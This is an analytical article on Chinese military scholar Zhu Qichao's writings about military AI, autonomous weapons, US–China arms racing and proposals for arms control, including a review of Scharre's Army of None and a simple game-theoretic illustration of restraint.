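# Zhu Qichao on military AI, arms racing and the control of autonomous weapons

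## Who Zhu Qichao is and what the dispute is about

Zhu Qichao is a Chinese scholar of military strategy and technology at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a university in Changsha that belongs to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Zhu studies how the United States is bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into its military, and warns of the dangers of autonomous weapons, which search for, select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Zhu calls for international rules on these weapons and also wants China to grow stronger in AI.

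Other Chinese authors hold much the same position, and Western analysts have criticized it. Some doubt that the United States and China are in an arms race at all. Others accept that there is a danger but doubt that China's calls for restraint are sincere, or that any agreement on such weapons could hold. Few of these analysts name Zhu. Most respond to the Chinese government or to Chinese military writers in general, so their objections apply to Zhu only to the extent that Zhu shares the view they criticize.

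### Posts and publications

Zhu's author notes over eight years all list NUDT as the employer. In 2017 Zhu was a professor at the university and director of its Center for National Security and Strategic Studies. By 2019 Zhu headed an institute for national security and military strategy there and was a research fellow at NUDT's think tank on defence science and technology strategy. By 2025 Zhu directed that think tank.

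Most of Zhu's argument appears in three texts. The earliest, *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, is a short opinion article published on 5 June 2017 in the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily. A week earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go.

Two years later Zhu, Wang Shu and Long Kun translated *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, into Chinese. Its author, Paul Scharre, is a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Zhu and Long, who was then a master's student at NUDT, also reviewed the book in the China International Strategy Review, an academic journal from Peking University. Zhu and Long (2019), in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war"), spend most of their fifteen pages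 retelling Scharre's arguments and give their own views mainly in asides and on the last pages.

Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025), the most recent of the three, appeared in the academic edition of People's Forum, a magazine linked to the Communist Party's newspaper. It covers much more than weapons, including intelligence work, infrastructure and government decision-making. Many of its examples come from American programmes, including "algorithmic warfare", a concept the Pentagon put forward in 2017.

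The two texts had different readerships. China Daily exists largely to reach foreigners. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, the analyst Elsa Kania (2020) discussed another article in the newspaper, in which a Chinese missile designer promised cruise missiles with a high level of AI. She wrote that its publication in English seemed to indicate that the information was meant for Western readers. A plea for restraint in the same newspaper could serve a similar purpose, since it requires little of China and makes the country look responsible. Zhu's 2025 article appeared in a Party journal, whose readers have different expectations, and it opens with a Central Committee resolution and a quotation from Xi Jinping.

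The 2017 article mostly lists dangers, and the 2025 article is mostly about what AI can do for Chinese security. This contrast is thin evidence that Zhu warns foreigners and encourages the Party, because the articles were published eight years apart and have different subjects. The review of Scharre, written in Chinese for Chinese specialists, covers the dangers in far more detail than the newspaper article did. The PLA also shares such warnings with its own soldiers. In May 2020 its newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), ran an opinion piece by another author on unreliable AI systems, shrinking human supervision and the temptation to strike first.

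### How much weight a PLA scholar's writing carries

Kania counts NUDT among the PLA's authoritative institutions, together with the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University. Strategists at all three expect AI to play a growing and perhaps decisive part in war. Engineers at NUDT also research weapons. One of its laboratories works on precision guidance and automatic target recognition, which lets a weapon pick out a target from sensor data. Not all of Zhu's colleagues share Zhu's emphasis. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars* summarises the views of Shi Haiming, an associate professor at NUDT, from Study Times, a newspaper for Party officials. Shi says that AI will upgrade the whole military chain and that China should seize the opportunity.

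A scholar's article is not policy, which comes from the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the armed forces, and, in international talks, from China's diplomats. For example, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI at a United Nations conference on 13 December 2021. Zhu Rongsheng (2021) reports the submission in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarised AI and how China and the United States might respond together"). Zhu Rongsheng is a researcher at Tsinghua University and a different person from Zhu Qichao.

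As of 2020, Kania found, the Central Military Commission had released no policy or strategy setting out its plans for AI, and the PLA had published nothing on how it tests such systems. Foreign analysts therefore rely on what individual experts write. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, collects the obstacles that Chinese defence experts describe. Such writing is good evidence of what people inside the system worry about and feel able to discuss, but weak evidence of what the PLA will build. Kania also cautions that reports in Chinese state media may be intended to mislead.

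Political limits also shape what a PLA scholar publishes, because the PLA is the Party's army and owes it obedience. The last page of Zhu and Long's review gives a fair idea of what those limits are. Having praised Scharre for looking beyond an American standpoint, they object that Scharre calls Syria and Iraq "rogue states" and uses the Japanese name, Senkaku, for the disputed islands that China calls the Diaoyu. They also reject what Scharre's afterword says about Russian bots and Chinese surveillance, and advise readers to judge such passages carefully. A PLA author probably could not have left those passages without comment, so the objections are little evidence of what Zhu thinks in private. By contrast, Zhu and Long discuss Scharre's technical, legal and ethical arguments freely and often with approval. The points Zhu does make deserve to be taken at face value unless there is a reason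 not to, but much less can be inferred from an omission, such as the absence of criticism of a Chinese weapons programme.

Zhu does not question the PLA's own programme of "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons, command and operations. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, calls it the focus of China's recent military reforms. PLA writers contrast it with the earlier stage of "informatized" warfare, which relies on sensors, networks and the fast movement of data. They expect AI and human officers to make command decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses, as Iida (2022) explains in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. In autumn 2017 Xi told the Party Congress to speed up the process, and a July 2019 defence white paper said that intelligentized war was on the horizon.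 Zhu's China Daily article came out a few months before Xi's speech, and the 2025 article years after intelligentization had become a Party goal.

### Degrees of human control

Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about what a person still does when the weapon attacks. Zhu and Long adopt Scharre's classification, which starts from a loop that the American fighter pilot John Boyd used to describe combat: observe, orient, decide, act. The side that completes the loop faster and more accurately tends to win. In this classification, a weapon's degree of autonomy depends on where the human stands in relation to the loop.

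| Position of the human | What happens before an attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine does part of the work, then waits until a human approves the attack | A precision-guided missile: a person chooses the target and the missile steers itself there |
| On the loop | The machine goes through the whole cycle while a human watches and can stop it | Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, when it fires on incoming missiles by itself |
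| Out of the loop | A human launches the weapon and has no further part in the attack | Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one |

Armed forces have practical reasons to move down this table, toward less human control. According to the review, Scharre thinks that a human and a machine working together will usually make the best combat system. But if dozens of missiles come at a ship at once, the crew can't approve every shot in time and can at most supervise. If the enemy jams the radio link to a drone, nobody can approve or stop its actions, so only a weapon that works alone is useful.

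The human's role depends partly on how a system is set. The crew of a ship with Aegis can decide how much to leave to the system. Kania makes the related point that an observer can't tell from the outside whether a drone is flying itself or being flown by a remote pilot. This is a problem for any treaty that would allow one and forbid the other.

The terminology is also confusing. Zhu and Long list all three rows of the table as kinds of autonomous weapon, but they take from Scharre a definition of an autonomous weapon as one that finds its target, decides to attack and attacks by itself. Only Harpy and Aegis in its automatic mode fit that definition. A guided missile that goes where a person sent it does not, and hardly anyone proposes to ban such missiles.

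Autonomy also differs from intelligence, which Scharre treats as a separate scale. An old thermostat that reacts to a single temperature is at the bottom, a programmable one is higher, and a driverless car that plans its own route is higher still. Harpy needs no machine learning to recognise a radar signal, yet it operates with the human out of the loop. A very capable system for recognising targets may still wait for an officer's approval. Kania observes that Chinese military authors write more often of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" than of autonomous ones. The PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" as early as 2011. A Chinese text about intelligentized weapons and an American one about autonomous weapons may therefore be about different weapons.

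### The Pentagon's directive and the Geneva talks

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's internal rule on autonomy in weapons and the best-known national policy in the field. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in 2023. Under the 2012 text, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. The directive regulates how the American armed forces develop and use such weapons but does not forbid them, and it binds no other country. Scharre, the American author whose work Zhu brought to Chinese readers, led the working group that drafted it, as Zhu and Long note. In 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart.

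States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". States add separate protocols to the treaty for particular weapons, including one that bans lasers designed to blind. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new protocol.

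A group of governmental experts has met under the CCW in Geneva to discuss *lethal* autonomous weapons, meaning those whose targets include people. Close to a hundred states, universities and non-governmental organisations had joined the discussions by 2019, when Zhu and Long judged in their review that the talks had produced nothing of substance. By then China had declared support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that Western critics question what the ban would cover.

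### Arms race and security dilemma

The two terms that recur most in this dispute are "arms race" and "security dilemma". An arms race is a pattern of behaviour in which rivals build up weapons in response to one another, faster than they otherwise would. A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other may respond in kind. A security dilemma can set off an arms race, but it doesn't always, because the frightened state may lack the money to compete or may choose to negotiate. An arms race can also start without a security dilemma, if one rival is arming for conquest and the other has read its intentions correctly.

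Chinese authors tend to combine the two. Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), argues that such weapons deepen the security dilemma and therefore make a new arms race unavoidable. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), argue that the United States may start a race by using AI in weapons. They recommend that China strengthen its own forces and promote global rules, and Zhu also favours doing both.

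The piece in PLA Daily offers a third model, the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. It argues that no great power dares to fall behind, so each will field AI systems that it knows to be unreliable. The choice of model affects the remedy. If fear drives the build-up, talks and openness about each side's intentions can slow it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a state would want the weapon even if it were certain that its rival would abstain, so reassurance alone achieves nothing, and the two sides would need an agreement that each can check and enforce.

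Showing that there is a race requires showing that each side is reacting to the other, and there is some evidence of this. In 2014 the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its lead over rivals through learning systems, human-machine teams and autonomous weapons. Research from the Hoover Institution concludes that such American initiatives evidently intensified China's efforts. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reports that Chinese experts frequently cite the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research on intelligent weapons. Qi's *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (June 2026) describes both countries as treating AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power.

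But the definition also requires that the build-up go faster than it otherwise would, which is harder to establish. According to Kania, the PLA's interest in AI goes back to the mid-1980s, when it began projects on robotics and on expert systems for military planning. That was some thirty years before the Third Offset. China might have pursued much of its present programme whatever the Pentagon did, in which case American restraint would slow it less than the term "arms race" implies. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre and the host, Anja Kaspersen, also cautioned against applying the arms-race analogy to AI.

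## How Zhu sees American military AI and the danger of a race

### The dangers Zhu listed in 2017

In the China Daily article, Zhu briefly lists five dangers of military AI. Zhu writes that AI will make wars "more precise, quicker and crueler", and that technologically advanced states will use unmanned systems to spare their own soldiers, which could put civilians at greater risk. Zhu doesn't explain why more precise weapons should hurt more civilians. Perhaps a government that risks no soldiers of its own goes to war more readily, or an enemy that can't reach any soldiers attacks civilians instead.

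Zhu also writes that AI may never replace human ingenuity, which will therefore matter more than the machines. An enemy could infect an AI system with malware, and a system out of control could kill innocent people. Blame would be hard to assign because some systems have a human in the loop and others don't. If drones caused a humanitarian catastrophe, those responsible might include the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer and the commander. Terrorists might also use AI to break into the control systems of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

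Most of these dangers would exist without a race. An army with no rival would still have to worry about hackers and about who is accountable for a mistake. Zhu does not use the term "arms race" or name the United States in the article. Zhu comes closest to the subject when the article remarks that a country can hardly ensure its absolute security alone any more, and when it mentions wars that start through a state's miscalculation.

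### Civilians and responsibility in the review of Scharre

The 2019 review of *Army of None* covers two of these dangers in much more detail, the risk to civilians and the question of blame. Zhu and Long report that Scharre tests autonomous weapons against three principles of the law of war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must not use weapons that cause needless suffering.

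Image recognition can help a weapon pick out military objects, but clutter and deliberate deception still defeat it. Telling soldiers from civilians is harder, since even professional soldiers often fail at it. Proportionality is fairly easy to judge in space or the deep sea, where there are no civilians, but much harder in a city, where a machine would have to weigh lives against military need. The ban on needless suffering hardly applies, because it concerns how a weapon injures people and not who or what decides to use it. Zhu and Long conclude that current AI can't easily satisfy the three principles. They leave open whether future systems could, given how quickly programs have mastered poker, quiz shows and Go.

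Zhu and Long call Scharre's treatment of ethics the best part of the book. One of its examples is a young girl who scouts for the Taliban. Human soldiers would feel pity for her, but a machine would shoot her without hesitation. Zhu and Long comment that this captures an essential difference between people and machines. They also report the opposing argument that machines don't torture, rape or take revenge and may cause less unintended damage. Zhu included no such counterargument when predicting in 2017 that war would become crueller.

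The review describes an "accountability gap". If nobody answers for a machine's mistakes, killing on the battlefield may become more casual. Scharre replies that the law of war binds people, not machines, so it can work only if people keep control of life-and-death decisions. Zhu and Long agree, writing that a machine with full power over such decisions would undoubtedly free war from legal restraint.

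### From fear of being second to "flash war"

Only the review, among Zhu's three texts, gives an account of racing, and it is Scharre's. As Zhu and Long retell it, nobody planned the military robotics revolution, and the American armed forces slid into it by sending large numbers of robots to fight terrorists. Scharre then surveys American projects, such as a long-range anti-ship missile and software that lets drones cooperate when the enemy disrupts their communications. The foreign examples include a South Korean sentry robot, Britain's Brimstone missile and a Russian combat robot called Platform-M. None of the examples that Zhu and Long pass on are from China.

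Each state fears that another will have autonomous weapons first and leave it at a disadvantage, so each develops them. This race is harder to stop because AI is mostly software, which anyone can copy for free and send across a border in a moment. The low technical threshold also makes it harder to stop, since the knowledge is easy to get and even high-school students can build robots.

Easy copying does not clearly make states race harder, however. If a rival can copy a weapon's software within months, a state gains little by being first and has less reason to hurry. Copying is a bigger problem for restraint, because an agreement between the great powers would not keep the software from smaller states or terrorists. The comparison with students is also limited, because a student can build a robot that moves around a room, but not the satellites, networks and long-range guns that a modern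 army connects to its AI.

States want these weapons partly for their speed. According to the review, the US military expects autonomy to shorten Boyd's combat loop to millionths or even billionths of a second. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two such systems fight each other before anyone notices. The comparison comes from the stock market. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes while automated programs traded with one another, and in 2012 faulty trading software nearly ruined the firm Knight Capital. Zhu and Long think the analogy fits cyberspace best, because systems there also interact in microseconds. But a stock exchange can suspend trading for everybody, whereas two enemies have no authority above them that can stop the fighting.

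Scharre's remedy is to keep a human in the system as a circuit breaker, and Zhu and Long endorse it. However, the accidents they retell show how hard that role is. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq trusted the system too much, and it shot down a friendly Tornado jet. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes trusted their automated system too little, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

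### Would autonomous weapons make war more likely?

Scharre applies two versions of strategic stability, an idea strategists developed for nuclear weapons. Under first-strike stability, neither side attacks because neither could destroy the other's means of retaliation. Under crisis stability, a confrontation does not turn into war by itself.

Some scholars argue that drone swarms favour the attacker and so weaken first-strike stability. According to Zhu and Long, Scharre replies that defenders can have swarms too, so the balance need not change. Weapons that work without a radio link might even improve stability, since they give an enemy less reason to open a war by attacking communications satellites.

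The main danger is in a crisis, when fast weapons leave leaders less time to think and leaders can't call off weapons they can't communicate with. Scharre gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. (Zhu and Long date the battle to 1812, the year the war began.) Armies with many autonomous weapons might likewise keep fighting after their governments had decided to stop.

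Scharre also gives a contrary argument, the "mad robot theory". If two leaders both believe that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, as most people do, they may be more careful around each other for fear of setting off something neither can control. This works only if leaders notice the risk before they deploy the weapons. It also doesn't help once a crisis has begun, because machines can't understand what a leader intends or what their own actions will lead to. Scharre borrows an image from Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, in which two sides pull on a knotted rope until nobody can untie it.

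Zhu and Long conclude that nobody can yet say whether autonomous weapons will strengthen or weaken stability, and that the question needs more observation and research. They are far more certain that people must keep control of lethal decisions.

Besides complaining of American bias, Zhu and Long make two substantive criticisms of Scharre's book. They say Scharre predicts that autonomous weapons will first strengthen the great military powers and later, as the technology spreads, help weaker countries, but does not analyse why. They also find his proposals for arms control too brief. They do not object to his account of how states come to race each other.

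### American programmes in the 2025 article

Zhu's 2025 article discusses how AI affects power between states, a subject Scharre had covered in little depth. Zhu argues that AI can greatly widen the gap between states. Leading countries, especially "hegemonic powers", use it to strengthen their position, while countries that depend on foreign technology become more vulnerable. Zhu also argues that a country that masters AI can overtake those ahead of it. This argument fits poorly with the review's description of AI as software that anyone can copy. Zhu now treats chip manufacturing as a bottleneck that China must break through, which would make little sense if the technical threshold were low in every part of AI.

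Zhu presents most of the American programmes in the article as examples of what AI can do, and does not criticise them. One is Gotham, which the American data-analysis company Palantir developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to join up data scattered across US intelligence agencies. Zhu writes that it combines text, locations and live images and suggests plans to commanders. He says it has made intelligence work in counter-terrorism much more efficient, but gives no figure. Palantir has also supplied software to Ukraine, and Zhu quotes without comment a sales claim by the company's chief executive, who compared such systems to tactical nuclear weapons used against conventional ones.

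Another example is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot with a rifle and an AI system for detecting targets. Zhu says that the US Marine Corps recently provided it to the Special Operations Command, and that it can identify enemies and take over soldiers' tasks. Zhu does not say whether a person must approve each shot, so a reader can't tell whether the robot is an autonomous weapon or a remote-controlled gun that helps its operator aim.

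Zhu sees the Pentagon's adoption of the phrase "algorithmic warfare" in 2017 as a change in the form of war, after which an advantage in algorithms matters the way command of the air and sea did before. The phrase comes from the official name of the team behind Project Maven, which C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes as a major effort to process video with AI.

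### Deep Green and Project Convergence against American sources

Zhu also discusses Deep Green, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to help commanders plan. In the unofficial English translation of the article, Zhu writes that DARPA launched it "in recent years". DARPA had posted its call for proposals almost eighteen years earlier, on 16 July 2007, as Sprenger reported that month in *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'* (2007). By April 2008 the University of Southern California had a $5.9 million share of the research, according to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008).

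Zhu also describes Deep Green as a system that proposes the best solutions for a commander to choose from. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, described almost the reverse in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. Officers would sketch their own options on a screen, and the software would calculate how each might turn out and warn them when a plan was going wrong. The target was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes, and later in three minutes. According to DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, leaders in the field generally did not want machine-made plans, but DARPA intended to sponsor some work on them anyway.

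The wrong date affects the argument about racing, because a new American project would suggest that the United States is speeding up. The project dates from 2007, so it shows only that the Pentagon wanted computers to help its commanders long before the present rivalry over AI, as the PLA did with its expert systems of the 1980s.

Project Convergence is a series of US Army exercises, begun in 2020, that link sensors to weapons through AI. Zhu names four of its AI systems and says that they cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. In the 2020 exercise in the Arizona desert, a system called Prometheus picked out targets in satellite images, and another, FIRESTORM, recommended which weapon should fire. Army officials gave C4ISRNET a much shorter starting time than Zhu does, saying that the process had shrunk from 20 minutes to 20 seconds,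 depending on the quality of the network.

Their timing also ended earlier than Zhu's. It ran from the collection of the sensor data to the order to fire, so it left out the shell's flight. In one test a cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. The shell would have needed 40 seconds even at an average of one kilometre per second, which is faster than an artillery shell can sustain over that distance. That shot is therefore unlikely to have taken less than a minute from detection to hit.

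There is some reason to doubt the 20-second figure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) says that the sequence was "supposedly" completed in that time. The defence publisher Janes had a reporter at the demonstration, and Roque's *Lessons learned* mentions multiple misfires. Later exercises were faster in some respects. In 2024 an Army adviser said that data reached weapons crews about a hundred times as fast as in the first exercise, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). The adviser attributed part of the improvement to simpler procedures, such as classifying less information as secret. Defense One also notes that some Russian artillery crews in Ukraine can target a position within three minutes of spotting it, without any advanced network.

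Zhu is right that the Americans have made targeting much faster, but overstates by how much. In the exercises, AI located the targets and a person then approved each attack, sometimes with a few clicks. Ross Coffman, the general in charge, told reporters that the technology to remove that person already exists but that the Army would not use it.

### The charge of hegemony

Elsewhere in the 2025 article, Zhu writes that certain major powers treat AI as a tool for preserving their hegemony and try to keep other countries from developing it. Zhu repeats the phrase "small yards with high fences", an American description of strict controls on a small number of technologies. As evidence, Zhu cites the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States, and the "Chip 4" group of chip-making economies. Zhu says that Washington adopted these measures for its own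 absolute security and that they have intensified the rivalry over digital technology.

This argument is more about trade and industry than about weapons. American chip policy may well aim to keep China behind, but that doesn't show that the Pentagon's programmes drive Chinese ones. Other Chinese authors make that connection directly. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, who describes the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy as an attempt to widen the US military's lead and urges China to catch up.

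American officers argue in much the same way. *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (Koester, 2020) reports that, at the end of the 2020 exercise, Coffman and General John Murray said the Army had to modernise because Russia and China had moved ahead while the United States was fighting two wars. The exercises were meant to restore American superiority. Each side thus justifies its programme by the other's, as one would expect in an arms race. These justifications are weaker evidence that either side is building faster than it otherwise would, because citing a foreign threat is also a good way to win funding.

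### The racing argument in premises

Zhu never sets out in one place the whole case that military AI leads to a dangerous race. The following account combines points from the three texts.

1. *AI gives the side that leads in it a large military advantage.* Zhu states this in 2025.
2. *The United States uses AI to preserve its dominance.* Zhu states this too in 2025, mainly on the evidence of chip policy.
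3. *States that fear being second build autonomous weapons because their rivals do.* Zhu and Long report this from Scharre and do not dispute it. Zhu's own claim in 2025 is that American measures have intensified competition over digital technology.
4. *Nobody can keep the technology to themselves, because software is easy to copy and the threshold is low.* Zhu and Long report this from Scharre, and Zhu's later concern about chips points the other way.
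5. *The resulting weapons can go wrong, and can start or widen a war that nobody wants.* Zhu states in 2017 that AI systems can be hacked and can kill innocent people. "Flash war" is Scharre's idea, and Zhu and Long leave open whether autonomous weapons make war more likely overall.
6. *The build-up therefore leaves every state less safe, including the leader.* Zhu does not state this conclusion. The closest passage is the remark in 2017 that no country can easily ensure its absolute security alone.

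Zhu thus asserts the premises about power but only reports those about racing. The term "arms race" appears only in the review's summary of Scharre, who has since cautioned against using it. The difference between asserting and reporting matters for policy because someone who accepts the first two premises but is unsure of the fifth has a good reason to build faster and a weaker one to hold back. Zhu's wish for both international rules and a stronger China is consistent with that position.

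## What Zhu recommends: law, unofficial dialogue and a stronger China

### The three proposals of 2017

Zhu ends the China Daily article with three recommendations. The first is a security dialogue run by think tanks from all countries, with the leading military-technology powers taking more responsibility. Zhu calls it "double-track", which probably means Track II, the usual term for unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The participants would exchange information, assess how easily hackers could break into networked devices, and estimate the effects of AI spreading to more countries and groups. They would also look for ways to prevent both attacks by non-state actors, such as terrorists, and wars that a government starts through miscalculation.

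Zhu also wants countries to work together on using AI for disaster warning, humanitarian aid and the fight against terrorism and cross-border crime. This cooperation would not restrict any weapon and could easily continue alongside a military build-up. It might help indirectly, because officials who already share flood warnings know whom to call in a crisis, but Zhu does not make that argument.

Zhu's last proposal is an international law on the use of AI as a weapon, which international organisations would help implement worldwide. He covers it in two sentences and doesn't say whether the law would ban any weapons or only regulate them, or who would check that states obey. Taken literally, a law on *use* would leave states free to develop and stockpile AI weapons. China's later declaration in Geneva also concerned only use, but a short newspaper article is weak evidence that Zhu intended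 this distinction.

### What the review says about arms control

The 2019 review of *Army of None* covers in more detail what such a law could contain. Zhu and Long report that Scharre thinks expecting states to keep AI out of their armed forces is as naive as expecting them to do without electricity, but that he has some hope for controls on lethal autonomous weapons.

Scharre concludes from earlier attempts at arms control that success depends on how terrible a weapon's effects seem, how useful armies think it is, and how well the parties cooperate. Controls have worked for weapons that caused more suffering or civilian deaths than their military value could justify, such as landmines and cluster bombs, and for weapons that threatened strategic stability, such as nuclear and chemical weapons.

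It is hard to show that autonomous weapons belong to either kind, so the case for a ban is unproven by Scharre's test. Zhu and Long leave open whether these weapons would make war more likely, and they report arguments that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

The review gives three reasons for the slow progress in Geneva. States don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Nobody yet knows how armies will use these weapons, in what settings, or with what effect on war. And each state wants to get as much as it can out of a new field. Zhu and Long think a bigger obstacle is that non-governmental organisations are driving the effort without the backing of a great military power. They write that great powers led most successful bans in the past.

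Two of the review's examples, the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, don't fit that claim. Campaigners and middle-sized states drove them, and the United States, Russia and China haven't joined either one. Such treaties can still change what many other armies do, but a treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would leave out the states with the most advanced programmes.

Scharre offers four options:

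1. Ban fully autonomous weapons.
2. Ban only autonomous weapons that target people.
3. Agree on rules of conduct for autonomous weapons.
4. Adopt a general principle that human judgment must keep a role in war.

The choice affects weapons that already exist. The first option would cover Harpy, the radar-hunting drone. The second would not, because Harpy targets equipment, although it may kill the people operating it. Under the third, states could keep Harpy but might agree not to fly it near a rival's border in peacetime. The fourth would let each government decide whether launching Harpy involves enough human judgment.

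Scharre rejects the common argument, made by the philosopher Peter Asaro, that machines that target people should be banned on grounds of human dignity. He points out that no law or tradition has ever given soldiers a right to a dignified death, and that machine guns and bombs do not offer one. He also does not expect public conscience to achieve much, because it has no fixed standard and is hard to measure.

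Zhu and Long do not choose among the four options, but they insist that people must keep control of life-and-death decisions, which is closest to the fourth. They believe that states already broadly agree that some human intervention is needed. If so, the fourth option would be the easiest to negotiate but would change the least.

### The programme of 2025

Zhu's 2025 article recommends that China work through the United Nations and contribute "Chinese solutions" on controlling the militarisation of AI and on defining data sovereignty, meaning a state's authority over its data. This is the closest the article comes to repeating the call for a law on AI weapons. Zhu also wants China to hold talks with the United States and the European Union to build "buffer zones" for managing risk, while deepening technical cooperation within BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, and the Shanghai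 Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body.

Most of the recommendations concern China itself. Zhu wants the country to make its own advanced chips and algorithmic frameworks so that foreigners can't cut off the supply. The algorithms should be explainable and hard to disrupt, so that officials can rely on them when making decisions. Zhu also recommends that the armed forces and civilian industry cooperate, with research tasks based on security needs and companies turning the results into products. The state would supervise sensitive uses of AI more strictly, keep a "negative list" for core areas of national security, and audit algorithms.

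Zhu sees this as a chance for "overtaking on a curve", a Chinese expression from motor racing. A driver who can't pass a faster car on the straight may be able to pass it on a bend, and a country that is behind in an established technology may get ahead when the technology changes.

In the 2017 article, Zhu wanted international rules to prevent the abuse of AI. By 2025 Zhu also sees them as something to compete over, calling technical standards and governance rules a new high ground in the rivalry between major powers. Zhu wants China to protect its core interests while the rules are being written. Governments usually try to shape treaties in their favour, so this does not make the proposals insincere, but it does mean that Zhu's general support for UN rules is little guide to which limits on Chinese weapons Zhu would accept.

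### Are restraint and a build-up consistent?

The two programmes are compatible. A country can make its own chips, and even develop autonomous weapons, while offering not to use them if others do the same. It may also get better terms if its rival knows that it could build them. Ding and Jiang combine the two aims more openly than Zhu does, recommending that China greatly improve its ability to fight with AI and also promote a global framework for AI in armaments. The United States does something similar. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in an essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), points to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy and an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

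The difficulty is how a build-up looks to the other side. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Two states each decide whether to field an autonomous weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one state gains from each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival fields the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This state fields the weapon | 3 or 5 | 2 |

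Suppose first that fielding the weapon against a rival that holds back yields 3. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back then yields 4*p* and fielding yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is one half, fielding yields 2.5 and holding back yields 2, while if *p* is four fifths, fielding yields 2.8 and holding back yields 3.2. Dialogue can help because a state that becomes more confident in its rival's restraint may change its own choice.

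Now suppose that fielding against a restrained rival is worth 5. The expected value of fielding is then 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, however likely the rival is to hold back. Even complete trust wouldn't help, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by fielding and only 4 by holding back. An enforceable agreement could change this. If it imposed a penalty of 1.5 on every state that fielded the weapon, holding back would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

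Dialogue has limits even in the first case. A state that secretly plans to field the weapon still prefers a restrained rival, because it then gets 3 rather than 2. This gives it a reason to promise restraint falsely, so its rival has reason to want more than promises.

A build-up of the kind Zhu recommends can lower the other side's estimate of *p*. American officials who see China linking its armed forces to its AI industry may conclude that China is less likely to hold back, even if the chips are mainly for civilian use. If their estimate falls from four in five to one in two, fielding replaces restraint as the better choice for the United States. The American programmes that worry Zhu can likewise lower China's estimate that the United States will hold back.

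Which of the two cases is closer to reality depends on what each side wants. The phrase "overtaking on a curve" suggests that being ahead is valuable in itself, as in the second case. So does Qi's essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, where Qi argues that the two countries face something worse than a security dilemma because both hope the technology will change the status quo in their favour rather than merely preserve it. But an unreliable weapon that might start an unwanted war is worth less to whoever fields it, so the dangers on Zhu's list are also reasons to think that the payoff is closer to 3.

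### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

A dialogue much like the one Zhu proposed in 2017 began in October 2019, though with only two countries. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) run these Track II talks on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

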